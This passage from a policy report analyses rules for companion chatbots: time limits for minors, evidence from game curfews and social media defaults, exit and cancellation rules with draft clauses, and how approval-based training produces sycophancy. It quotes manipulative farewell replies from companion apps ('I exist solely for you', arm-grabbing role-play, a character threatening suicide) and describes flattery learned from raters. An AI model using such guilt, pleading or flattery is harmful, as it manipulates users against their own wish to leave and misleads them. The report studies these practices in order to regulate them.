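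Unlike ordinary parental controls, the lock protects children whose parents never look at the settings, but it is weak when a parent approves everything. SB 1119 requires operators to promote the controls to parents, and an operator could easily do this by messaging parents at 8 p.m. that their child has run out of time, with a button to add more. The ban on dark patterns in these controls would cover a deceptive message, but it might not cover a polite one sent every evening.

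### One evening with two operators

Suppose Maya is 14 and has no linked parent account. Operator A runs a study helper and a role-play app, which both count as companion chatbots. Operator B runs a rival companion app. Both operators apply the default settings correctly.

| Time | What Maya does | A's count | B's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00–4:45 | History homework with A's study helper | 45 minutes | 0 |
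| 5:30–6:30 | Role-play in A's other app, until the session limit | 1 hour 45 minutes | 0 |
| 8:00–8:15 | More role-play, until A's daily limit | 2 hours | 0 |
| 8:15–9:15 | Chat on B's app, until the session limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 9:20–10:20 | A second session on B's app, until B's daily limit | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 10:20–11:00 | Short videos | 2 hours | 2 hours |

Maya has chatted for four hours, and neither operator has broken the law. The five-minute gap at 9:15 is long enough because the statute sets no waiting time between sessions. A third operator would allow her another two hours of chatting. The daily limit also doesn't count time she spends chatting while signed in as her older brother.

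The cap counts A's two apps together, but limiting Maya's total would require adding up her time across companies. Operators could share their records, but each would then learn a good deal about her evenings. It would be less intrusive for her phone to keep the count and send each app only whether she has time left. SB 1119 already requires operators to use an age signal from the operating system, so a similar channel exists. The phone's count would still leave out time on a school laptop unless the two devices shared a count.

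### Curfews and caps on games

South Korea's 2011 "Cinderella law" barred children under 16 from playing online games from midnight to 6 a.m., and the system cut players off at midnight, according to *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan*. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that internet use fell only in the first two years, and that South Korea abolished the law in 2021 because it was outdated and basically ineffective. The law had been written for computer games and largely left out phone games, which many teenagers switched to. South Korea kept a separate scheme that lets families choose the hours to block.

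China set much stricter limits. From November 2019, game companies had to limit players under 18 to 1.5 hours a day, or three hours on public holidays, and keep them out between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of these rules. It uses records from Unity, whose software runs many mobile games, covering 2.4 billion player profiles and about seven billion hours of play. It defines heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week, and compares the eleven weeks before the 2019 rule with the eleven weeks after it. The share of profiles with heavy play rose from 0.77% to 0.88%, and average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. After the stricter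 2021 rule, the share with heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59%.

These figures rule out a dramatic success, but they are weaker evidence about children than the headline result suggests. The records did not separate minors from adults, who were not subject to the rules. If minors held a quarter of the heavily used profiles and the rule had stopped every one of them, the heavy share would have fallen only from 0.77% to about 0.58%. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a change as practically important only if it doubled the odds of heavy play or, by the same standard, halved them, so even this drop would not have counted. Heavy play also rose as much or more in many other countries during the same weeks, and that general rise could hide a moderate reduction among Chinese children.

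Yang and colleagues surveyed 459 rural adolescents, average age 14, in September 2021 and twice more over the following year. Their average reported play fell from about 3.0 to 2.4 hours a week. The third of the group who had scored as addicted at the start reported a larger fall, from 3.5 to 2.6 hours, and their average addiction score dropped below the cutoff. The researchers credit the policy, but they had no comparison group, and people selected for unusually high scores tend to score closer to average the next time even without any intervention. Children who know that the law forbids more than three hours in a normal week may also underreport their play.

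Zendle and colleagues list several ways around the Chinese limits, including playing games that do not comply, using software that disguises the player's location, and using an adult friend's or relative's account. They looked for a burst of new accounts after the 2019 rule and found slightly fewer installations than before. This is some evidence that children did not open second accounts, but a child who borrows a relative's account doesn't need to install anything. Yang and colleagues describe children who register with a parent's identity card or trick a relative into a face scan, and indulgent grandparents who hand over the phone. They also cite a report that minors turned to short videos after games were restricted.

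Social media bans have had the same problem. A 2026 study found that as many as 85% of young people in Australia could get around the country's ban for under-16s, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*.

### Defaults and self-set limits on social media

In March 2023 TikTok announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could enter a passcode to continue past it. Internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, reported by NPR and Kentucky Public Radio in October 2024, show that average use among teenagers fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. According to the documents, TikTok judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage, and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce the time spent.

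Virginia passed a stronger version of this default, which was due to take effect on January 1, 2026. The law limits users under 16 to one hour a day on each social media service unless a parent changes the limit. It would have been the closest test of California's rule, but the industry group NetChoice challenged it in court, and there appear to be no published results on how it affected children's use.

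Limits that people set for themselves have done better. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. Some received an app that let them set a daily time limit for each of their other apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Nobody paid them to use the app, but over twelve weeks they spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media and similar apps than the control group, about 16% less.

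People who already used their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have no use for a tool that restricts them tomorrow, so the researchers treat the reduction as evidence of self-control problems. They estimate from their model that such problems account for 31% of social media use. In another part of the experiment, they paid people to cut back for about three weeks. These people kept using their phones less after the payments stopped, so habit evidently accounts for some of the use as well.

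| Limit | Who can lift it | Easy ways around it | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's curfew | Nobody | Phone games, an adult's account | Little, and reportedly short-lived |
| China's caps | Nobody | An adult's account or identity card | No fall across all players; about half an hour a week less in one survey |
| TikTok's 60-minute default | The teenager, at once | None needed | About 1.5 minutes a day less |
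| Limits in the Allcott experiment | The user, mostly from the next day | Another device | 22 minutes a day less |

The Asian rules were strict, but children who wanted to keep playing could get around them by using relatives' phones. Teenagers could lift TikTok's default so easily that few needed to evade it. In the experiment, a person who wanted to continue at 11 p.m. had agreed to the limit that morning and could not loosen it until the next day. In terms of the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self set the rule and the impulsive self could not immediately cancel it. TikTok's passcode probably needed a similar delay.

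The comparison is limited because the participants were adults who had volunteered for a study of phone use. A lonely 14-year-old who wants to talk to a character all night may not choose any limit. The experiment also tracked only phones, so some participants may have switched to a computer.

SB 1119 falls between these examples. Unlike a teenager on TikTok, the child can't lift the limit, but the child hasn't chosen it either and may look for a way around it. Much then depends on the parent. In *The Pros and Cons of Online Competitive Gaming*, a survey of 184 children and their parents, children whose parents set time limits reported gaming one to two hours a day, compared with three to four hours for the others. Parents who set limits probably differ in other ways too, so the limits may explain only part of that gap.

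For adults, a drafter could require the choice and leave the number to the user. Sweden did this for online gambling in July 2020, when a temporary regulation obliged players to set limits on their own login time. *Two-resolution state modelling of intermittent online gambling activity* (2026) tracks play at one operator before and after the change, but with no comparison group it can't show whether the limits worked. A version for companion chatbots might read:

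1. An operator shall ask each adult user, on opening an account and every six months afterward, to choose a daily time limit or to decline one. Both choices shall be equally prominent.
2. A lower limit applies at once. A higher limit, or the removal of a limit, applies from the next day.
3. The chatbot shall not comment on the user's choice or ask the user to change it.

### A protective default compared with an off switch

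For adults, the European Commission has instead proposed an opt-out. Its proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, 2026, would require services to let users disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that a company could reasonably foresee would encourage it (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). These features would be on by default, so users would have to find the setting to turn them off. The examples in Article 17 are autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council must still agree to the proposal. It would apply twelve months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

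The Commission prefers defaults for minors. Under the same proposal, in-game currencies stay off for them until a parent approves. A companion proposal from September 2026, the EU KIDS Act, covers AI companions and general chatbots, and its protections apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18. Users aged 13 and 14 would have only supervised "mini accounts" on social media and video platforms, with restricted screen time, according to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026). California has gone beyond defaults for some features. On the day he signed SB 1119, Governor Newsom also signed AB 1709, which bans autoplay and feeds based on a user's history on social media for users under 16, according to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026).

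Michael McGrath, the European commissioner for consumer protection, presented the Digital Fairness Act as offering "more choice and control for consumers" (*European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The argument has some force, because many adults like autoplay and a law that turns it off for everyone makes them turn it back on. The Commission considered and rejected that option, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Agustin Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation welcomed the proposal as a way to give people back control over their time and money (Kitson, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, 2026).

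European Digital Rights, a network of civil rights groups, had asked for more in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), which called for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the network, argues that the off switch leaves users to protect themselves from designs that companies test and profit from. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made a legal protection hard to use and people blamed the law. She also worries that a company might cite the switch to defend a feature that is unlawful anyway.

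She points out that 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted to opt in to such features. Slaughter and May's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that 70% of respondents supported new binding rules. If the 58% is a share of that group, it amounts to only about 41% of all respondents. People who answer a Commission consultation are also not typical consumers.

A calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Take 1,000 adults and a feature that lets a character message the user first. Suppose that on reflection 300 would want it off and 700 would want it on, and that only 10% of people ever change a setting.

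| | Off switch: feature starts on | Protective default: feature starts off |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather have it off, but have it on | 270 | 0 |
| Would rather have it on, but have it off | 0 | 630 |

Turning a feature off by default does more good than offering an off switch if having the unwanted feature harms a person more than 2.3 times (630/270) as much as going without a wanted one harms someone else. The off switch is therefore better for a small convenience that few people regret, while the default is better for a feature that keeps some users up until 3 a.m.

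The 10% figure is unlikely to be the same in both cases, because the company wants the feature on. An off switch gives it a reason to make the setting hard to find, while a protective default gives it a reason to show everyone a clear invitation to turn the feature on. If 80% of those who want the feature then do so, only 140 people go without it, and the protective default does less harm overall even if having the feature unwanted is only slightly more than half as bad for a person as going without it when they want it. Some of the 300 who don't want the feature will also accept the invitation. If 100 of them do, having it unwanted must be at least 140/170, or about 0.8, times as bad as going without it for the protective default to do less harm, which is still far below 2.3.

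This favors protective defaults for features that a company will be eager to advertise, as long as the law limits how often it may ask users to change them. An off switch needs more support. It has to be easy to find, the feature has to stay off after an update, and the company must not nag the user to turn it back on. Article 29 of the proposed Act could help, since it bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). The Act's list of banned dark patterns also covers repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

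In a statement from the think tank ITIF (2026), its head of European technology policy, Patrick Grady, rejects the whole category and calls "addictive design" a made-up term. He argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on excessive use could cover books and television. He is right that heavy use is not a diagnosis, but a consumer law doesn't need one. The participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues had no diagnosis either, and they still used less when they could commit to limits in advance. A drafter who relies on that evidence should address use that people themselves want to reduce and leave the word "addictive" out of the statute.

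### Homework and dependence count the same

A time limit, like a break rule, applies regardless of how the user spends the time. Maya's 45 minutes of history homework used up more than a third of her allowance with operator A, and 45 minutes of pleading with a jealous boyfriend character would have used up the same amount. If she had done the role-play first, the limit might have cut off her homework.

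Research on games supports the objection. Zendle and colleagues cite large studies in which total playing time explained little of the variation in players' wellbeing. They also cite interviews in which people described gaming as a disorder when it interfered with what they wanted from life, while esports players who played just as intensively had made it part of their lives. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the benefit of giving up AI assistants also did not depend on how long people said they used them.

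The KIDS Act tries to regulate dependence directly. It would require providers of AI companions open to minors to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Roeingh raises two questions that don't have good answers yet: where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider can test for a harm that may take months to appear.

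The best argument for a time limit is that minutes are easy to check, while a rule on dependence requires someone to judge a child's private conversations. The operator would make that judgment, and it would gain from deciding that a child is fine. A limit also protects sleep and time with other people, whatever the child is chatting about. Parents can raise the limit if a child needs more time for schoolwork, which the Chinese rules did not let them do.

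Letting parents adjust the time limit doesn't help a child whose parents have not linked an account. A legislature could help by exempting time spent in a separate study mode from the limit. To keep operators from relabeling role-play as study, the mode would have to exclude characters, personal conversation and notifications. An inspector could test this by trying to start a romantic conversation during an algebra lesson. Children would still manage some chatting in study mode, but a tool restricted to schoolwork would have little appeal as a companion.

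A fixed cap for adults would restrict a disabled person who relies on a chatbot for company as much as someone who wants to stop and can't, and an adult has no parent to raise the limit. Letting adults set their own limits avoids this, but it doesn't help those who choose not to set one.

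## Writing a rule on leaving, with the record of dark-pattern regulation

An exit rule applies when the user wants to stop and the product makes stopping harder, unlike a time limit, which ends a session that the user may want to continue.

People leave a companion chatbot by ending a conversation, canceling a subscription or deleting an account. Ending a conversation takes seconds and may happen every day, and the usual obstacle is something the character writes. When a user cancels a subscription, the obstacle is more often the interface, such as a hidden link or a series of discount offers. Deleting an account can involve both kinds of obstacle. It also removes the character and everything the user has told it, so an attached user may feel that they are ending a relationship.

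Removing the app, cancelling the subscription and closing the account are separate steps. A user who removes the app may still be paying for a subscription through the app store, and cancelling the subscription leaves open an account through which the character can send messages.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. In a study of conversations on three apps, nearly a quarter of users typed a farewell before they left, more often after long conversations. A farewell lets the chatbot respond before the user leaves, whereas the operator of a video feed learns that a viewer has gone only when the scrolling stops.

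In 2025, the researchers then audited how six apps replied to farewells. They opened new conversations, exchanged four messages, sent an ordinary farewell such as "I think I'll log off now," and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people independently sorted them into six manipulative tactics or none. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellness, used none. The headline rate of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and the rate across all six is 31%.

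Three preregistered experiments with about 3,450 American adults tested the tactics' effects. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, then sent a farewell. The companion replied with a randomly assigned message, either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines results from the audit and both experiments.

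| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" (leaving too soon) | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" (emotional neglect) | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
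| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" (fear of missing out) | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm in the story (restraint) | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares total more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. Promising one more thing raised the number of messages by more than 14 times the neutral figure, the source of the widely quoted "14x." In absolute terms, people stayed about 80 seconds longer.

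Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics but not the extra time, because annoyed people wrote a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the user had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of these, the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the user answered politely, apparently to avoid being rude to the software. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity tactic worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it does not depend on an established bond.

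The last column of the table matters most for drafting a rule. Clinging and coercive replies made people want to quit the app, warn others about it and hold the fictional company liable. The curiosity message kept people on the app longest and did not increase any of these reactions. Customer complaints may therefore lead companies to drop the crudest tactics but keep the most effective one.

The experiments are a limited guide to real use because the participants had no history with the character and nobody followed them for longer than one session. Over time, repetition could dull the effect, or attachment could strengthen it. A user who lost 80 seconds saying goodnight every evening would lose about eight hours a year, which for most people is an annoyance rather than a serious harm. The case for an exit rule depends less on the size of this harm than on how small a burden the rule imposes.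 The audit also can't show that anyone designed the replies. A model may have learned them from romantic fiction or from training on engagement, so a law that required proof of intent would probably miss many of them.

### Companions that resist a breakup

The evidence on longer relationships comes from interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) with 16 people from seven countries who had dated an AI companion as young adults. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman wanted to leave a possessive character on Character.AI, and it replied that it would kill itself if she did. Another decided to delete her app after an exam, and the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. A third went to visit her boyfriend and received notifications from her companion asking why she was with someone else.

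Less dramatic habits had a similar effect. Participants described companions that ended every turn with a question, so conversations never reached a natural close. One woman's companion picked fights and then blocked her. Making up with it quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay.

Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they use people's impulse to look after a relationship for the benefit of the product. Their first recommendation to developers is to let users leave. The study had 16 participants, some of whom had already posted about their relationships online, so it can't show how common these experiences are. It does point to two gaps in a rule about farewells. If only about a quarter of users say goodbye, most departures never trigger the rule, and the constant questions and later notifications may matter more for users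 who leave without saying it. All the participants were also adults, whom the American exit provisions don't cover.

### Two legal texts and four ways to answer "goodnight"

China's Article 19 is the most direct exit provision now in force. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, it requires providers to offer convenient ways to leave, such as an on-screen control, a voice command or a keyword. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and must not obstruct the exit "through continued interaction." The rule covers users of any age.

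California's SB 1119 requires only reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from discouraging a child's breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, so a single bad reply isn't necessarily a violation. If the chatbot gave the same reply in hundreds of tests, that would be good evidence of a violation.

Suppose a 15-year-old types "goodnight" and gets one of these four replies. The table assumes that the session otherwise closes normally.

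| Reply | China, Article 19 | California, SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodnight. Sleep well." | No breach | No breach |
| "Goodnight! Come and see me first thing tomorrow. I'll be waiting." | Probably no breach, since it does not delay the exit | Covered if it becomes a routine, because it urges frequent return |
| "Sleep well. Oh, but there's something I've never told you." | Breach, since it answers an exit with a new topic | Arguable; it never asks the child to stay |
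| "Already? I'll be so lonely. Please don't leave me." | Breach | Covered; it discourages the break |

The two texts treat the second reply differently because Article 19 covers leaving, while SB 1119 also covers attempts to draw the user back. The third reply uses the tactic that worked best in the experiments, and it is the hardest case under SB 1119 because an operator could argue that the character was only being talkative. A drafter can rule out that defense by naming the prohibited behavior, such as asking any question or raising a new topic in reply to a farewell.

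Article 19 also has a gap, because it applies when a user requests an exit, and an operator could claim that only its official keyword counts as a request. A user who types "goodnight" instead of "exit" would then get no protection. The rule should cover any message that a reasonable person would understand as ending the conversation. Mistakes will occur, since people in a role-play say goodnight to characters without meaning to log off, but the user only has to type again to continue.

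The operator's crisis protocol has to override the exit rule when a goodbye suggests that the user may be suicidal. A chatbot following only the exit rule could respond to "goodbye, you won't hear from me again" by wishing the user a good night and then not writing again. Operators could abuse this exception, so the reply should come from the protocol's standard text and not from the character.

Article 8 of the Chinese Measures more broadly prohibits using emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm the user's interests. This could cover a character that begs a user not to cancel a subscription. The fines are small, so the power to suspend the service is the more serious threat. According to Latham & Watkins, where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if someone's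 life or health is harmed.

### Cookie banners and the missing "reject" button

Websites have had to let users refuse tracking for years, which is a kind of exit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It requires consent to be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give, but it does not prescribe any button.

For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues collected the consent pop-ups of 680 popular British websites that used pop-ups from the five leading suppliers. They checked for three minimum conditions: consent had to be explicit, refusing everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box could be pre-ticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. About half had no button to reject everything, and only 12.6% had one that took no more clicks to reach than the accept button.

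In a small experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page of a consent notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Whether the notice appeared as a banner or blocked the page made no difference.

Enforcement improved once regulators turned the general principle into a demand for a specific button. At the end of 2021, the French data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. Google introduced a "Reject all" button in Europe a few months later. The Austrian privacy group noyb tried a similar approach on a larger scale in 2021, when it sent more than 500 companies draft complaints with instructions for fixing their cookie banners. It reported that the companies fixed 42% of the violations within a month, though most still hadn't fixed all of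 theirs.

A button can also be visible but not work. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) used software to operate the cookie notices on 97,000 websites popular in the EU and then check which cookies the sites set. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably kept collecting data after the user refused. A person looking at the banner would have thought these sites were complying. The equivalent in a chatbot is an "End chat" button that closes the window while the character keeps sending messages to the user's phone.

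### Germany's cancellation button

Since July 1, 2022, Germany has required companies that let consumers sign up online for continuing paid services to provide a cancellation button. The button, labeled "cancel contracts here" or something equally clear, must lead directly to a page where the customer identifies the contract. A second button, labeled "cancel now," completes the process. Both must be permanently available and easy to find, and the company must immediately confirm that it has received the cancellation.

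Many companies did not comply with the law at first. Germany's consumer advice centers checked 840 websites in the months after it took effect and found that only about a third met the requirements. Some had no button, and others hid it or added steps. The centers sent formal warnings and took some companies to court, where judges rejected designs that hid the button or required a customer password first.

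This result shows poor compliance, but also that violations were easy to detect. A handful of staff with web browsers could check hundreds of companies because the statute specified what to look for. Under a general ban on "making cancellation unreasonably difficult", they would have had to argue about each site. Some disputes remained despite the precise wording. In May 2025 the Federal Court of Justice had to decide whether the duty covered a membership paid for with a single fee, and ruled that it did.

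The German law also lets customers cancel at any time without notice if a company does not provide the required buttons. The company then loses the protection of its minimum terms, and each customer can enforce the penalty without a prosecutor. This would suit small companion apps that no regulator is likely to investigate, although it would make little difference where subscriptions already run from month to month.

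Even a perfect cancel button helps only people who remember that they are paying. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used payment card records to study ten popular services. Cancellations jumped in the months when a customer's card was replaced, because the customer had to decide actively whether to continue. The paper estimates that inattention raises sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service. A law on cancellation therefore needs to require renewal reminders as well as a button.

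### Click-to-cancel and the Amazon settlement

In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a general "click-to-cancel" rule, which required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on July 8, 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. The court found that the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis, which the agency must publish when a rule will affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. It did not decide whether the requirement itself was a good one. The FTC took the first steps toward a new rule in early 2026.

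A legislature that puts an exit duty into the statute avoids this risk. If it leaves the details to an agency, it should expect companies to challenge the agency's procedure as well as the rule.

The annulment left in force the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges but does not define "simple." The act already applies to companion apps that sell automatically renewing subscriptions in the United States. States have added more detailed requirements. California's renewal law, as amended effective July 2025, requires companies to let customers cancel through the medium they used to sign up. A company may still show a last-minute offer online, but only beside a button that lets the customer finish cancelling.

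The FTC sued Amazon under the 2010 statute in June 2023, alleging that the company had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and had deliberately made it hard to leave. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad," after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. According to the FTC, the process took customers through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon settled in September 2025, shortly after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

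The sum shows that a general standard can have force when a well-funded agency enforces it against a company with extensive internal records. But the case took more than two years after the FTC sued, and the agency alleged that the cancellation process had been in place for years before that. European authorities obtained a specific design change sooner, though without refunds. In 2022, after consumer groups complained to them, Amazon agreed to let customers in Europe leave Prime in two clicks through a prominent button. Few companion apps are large enough to justify a case like the American one, and their manipulative replies vary from one conversation to the next, so an agency would have no single process to diagram in court.

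### The European Union's proposed rules

The proposed Digital Fairness Act combines a general ban with specific duties. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by consumer or privacy law. Article 10 would apply to every business with an online interface, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

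An annex lists patterns that would be illegal in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) counted ten in a draft, and its summary mentions fake notifications. Stanciuc gives false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups as examples. These come mostly from online shopping. A character's plea to stay would probably have to be judged under the general ban, and a court would have to decide whether a line of dialogue is part of an "interface". The Commission could settle this by adding manipulative farewells to the list, which the proposal lets it extend without a new law.

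Two definitions in the proposal would help a user who had been talked into staying. Sibony and colleagues point out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision," so a consumer would not have to spend money to be protected. It also recognizes that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances as well as from age or disability. Someone who turns to an AI companion after a bereavement might qualify, although the text quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog requires a misfortune serious enough to impair judgment. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission estimates that the Act and its accompanying measures could prevent €13.7 billion in harm a year, including the value of lost time.

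The subscription rules are more concrete. Companies would have to include a termination button for every online subscription, let customers cancel online in a few clicks, and send renewal reminders. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial* that Article 20 would also require companies to remind customers before a free trial becomes a paid plan and to get their active acceptance of the change. This would reverse the usual default, in which a customer who does nothing starts paying when the trial ends. For freemium companion apps, the acceptance requirement could matter more than the termination button.

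The proposal would also make any breach of the new digital duties automatically unfair. An authority would only have to show that the termination button was missing, whereas to act against a farewell message under the general ban, it would have to prove that the message was likely to manipulate users. This difference in the burden of proof is the main reason a rule requiring a specific button is easier to enforce.

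### Compliance in form only

A company that does not want to offer a required feature will usually build the weakest version the rule's wording allows. Companies have done this with cookie banners and cancellation buttons, and each of the common methods they used has a likely counterpart in a chatbot.

| What companies did | Likely chatbot version | Wording that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Put the refusal button on a second page | "End chat" inside a settings menu | The control is visible on the chat screen at all times |
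| Kept tracking after a refusal | The character sends messages after the user leaves | The chatbot sends nothing until the user starts a new session |
| Demanded a password before cancellation | Deletion only after the user signs in and chats with the character | The user may confirm by email, and the character takes no part |
| Added pages of offers and warnings | The character begs for another chance | One confirmation page, with the cancel button always in view |

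A more detailed rule gives companies more wording to design around. It is probably best to specify the required controls for subscriptions and deletion, where every honest company can offer the same few steps, and to test results for conversations, where what the product says can make it harder to leave. The exit test proposed earlier, in which an inspector sends several hundred farewells and counts the evasive replies, would catch replies that use curiosity to keep the user talking, which no button can prevent.

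Opponents can reasonably reply that some users like a companion to miss them. People do choose clingy characters for role-play, and a flat goodnight after a romantic evening might feel like a malfunction. The rule can allow affectionate goodbyes such as "Goodnight, I loved talking to you," which neither ask for anything nor open a new subject. It could also let users turn on pleading in the settings, provided the character never suggests this. That option should not be available to children, and it should never apply to cancellation or deletion, where pleading protects the company's income.

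### Deleting an account and the companion with it

Lawmakers have given account deletion less attention than subscriptions. California's AB 656, signed in October 2025, requires large social media platforms to provide a clear "Delete Account" button and to delete the user's personal data along with the account. It was not written for companion chatbots. In China, Article 16 gives users of covered services options to copy and delete their chat histories.

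The right to a copy matters here because a user who wants the relationship to end may still hesitate to erase two years of conversations. Offering a copy before deletion lets them leave without losing the history. A waiting period can also help, since people sometimes delete an account in anger and regret it. But it gives the company time to win them back, so the character has to remain silent until the period ends.

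### Draft text for an exit rule

The clause below combines buttons with a limit on what the chatbot may say.

1. An operator shall show a control labeled "End chat" on the chat screen at all times. In voice chat, the words "end chat" shall have the same effect.
2. When a user ends a chat, or sends a message that a reasonable person would understand as a farewell, the chatbot may send one closing reply. The reply shall not ask a question, raise a new subject, express distress at the user's departure, or urge the user to stay or return. The chatbot shall then send nothing until the user writes again.
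3. An operator shall provide controls labeled "Cancel subscription" and "Delete account" on its website and in its app. Each shall lead to a single confirmation page. No character shall take part in either process.
4. Before deleting an account, an operator shall offer the user a copy of the chat history and cancel any subscription. If an app store bills the user, the operator shall provide a direct link to the store's cancellation page.
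5. A deleted account shall remain recoverable for 14 days. The operator shall send no messages during that time except a confirmation.
6. If a control required by paragraph 3 is missing or does not work, the user owes no charges from the date of the first attempt to use it.
7. Paragraph 2 does not apply where a message suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. The operator shall then follow its crisis protocol.

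Paragraph 2 would permit the first of the four replies to "goodnight" and prohibit the other three. It is also the paragraph most vulnerable to a free speech challenge in an American court. If a judge struck out paragraph 2, the rest of the clause would still work, but a character could again respond to a goodbye by bringing up a secret it had never told.

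## Writing a rule against flattery and excessive agreement

A chatbot that reminds a user to take breaks, keeps to a time limit and says a plain goodbye can still tell her she is right throughout the conversation. A rule against this is harder to write than a rule on breaks or exit, because the same words can be flattery or kindness depending on the conversation.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

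Raters need only a slight taste for flattery to produce a model that flatters often. When raters compare two replies, A and B, developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives every reply a score *r*, so that:

- chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over an equally accurate plain one 55% of the time. The flattering reply then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training shifts the chatbot toward high-scoring replies, while a penalty of strength *β* keeps it close to the original model. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of a flattering reply rise by a factor of exp(0.2/*β*). When *β* is 0.1, that factor is about 7.4, which raises the share of flattering replies from 10% to 45%.

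*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found in real rating data that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's stated views. Raters also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

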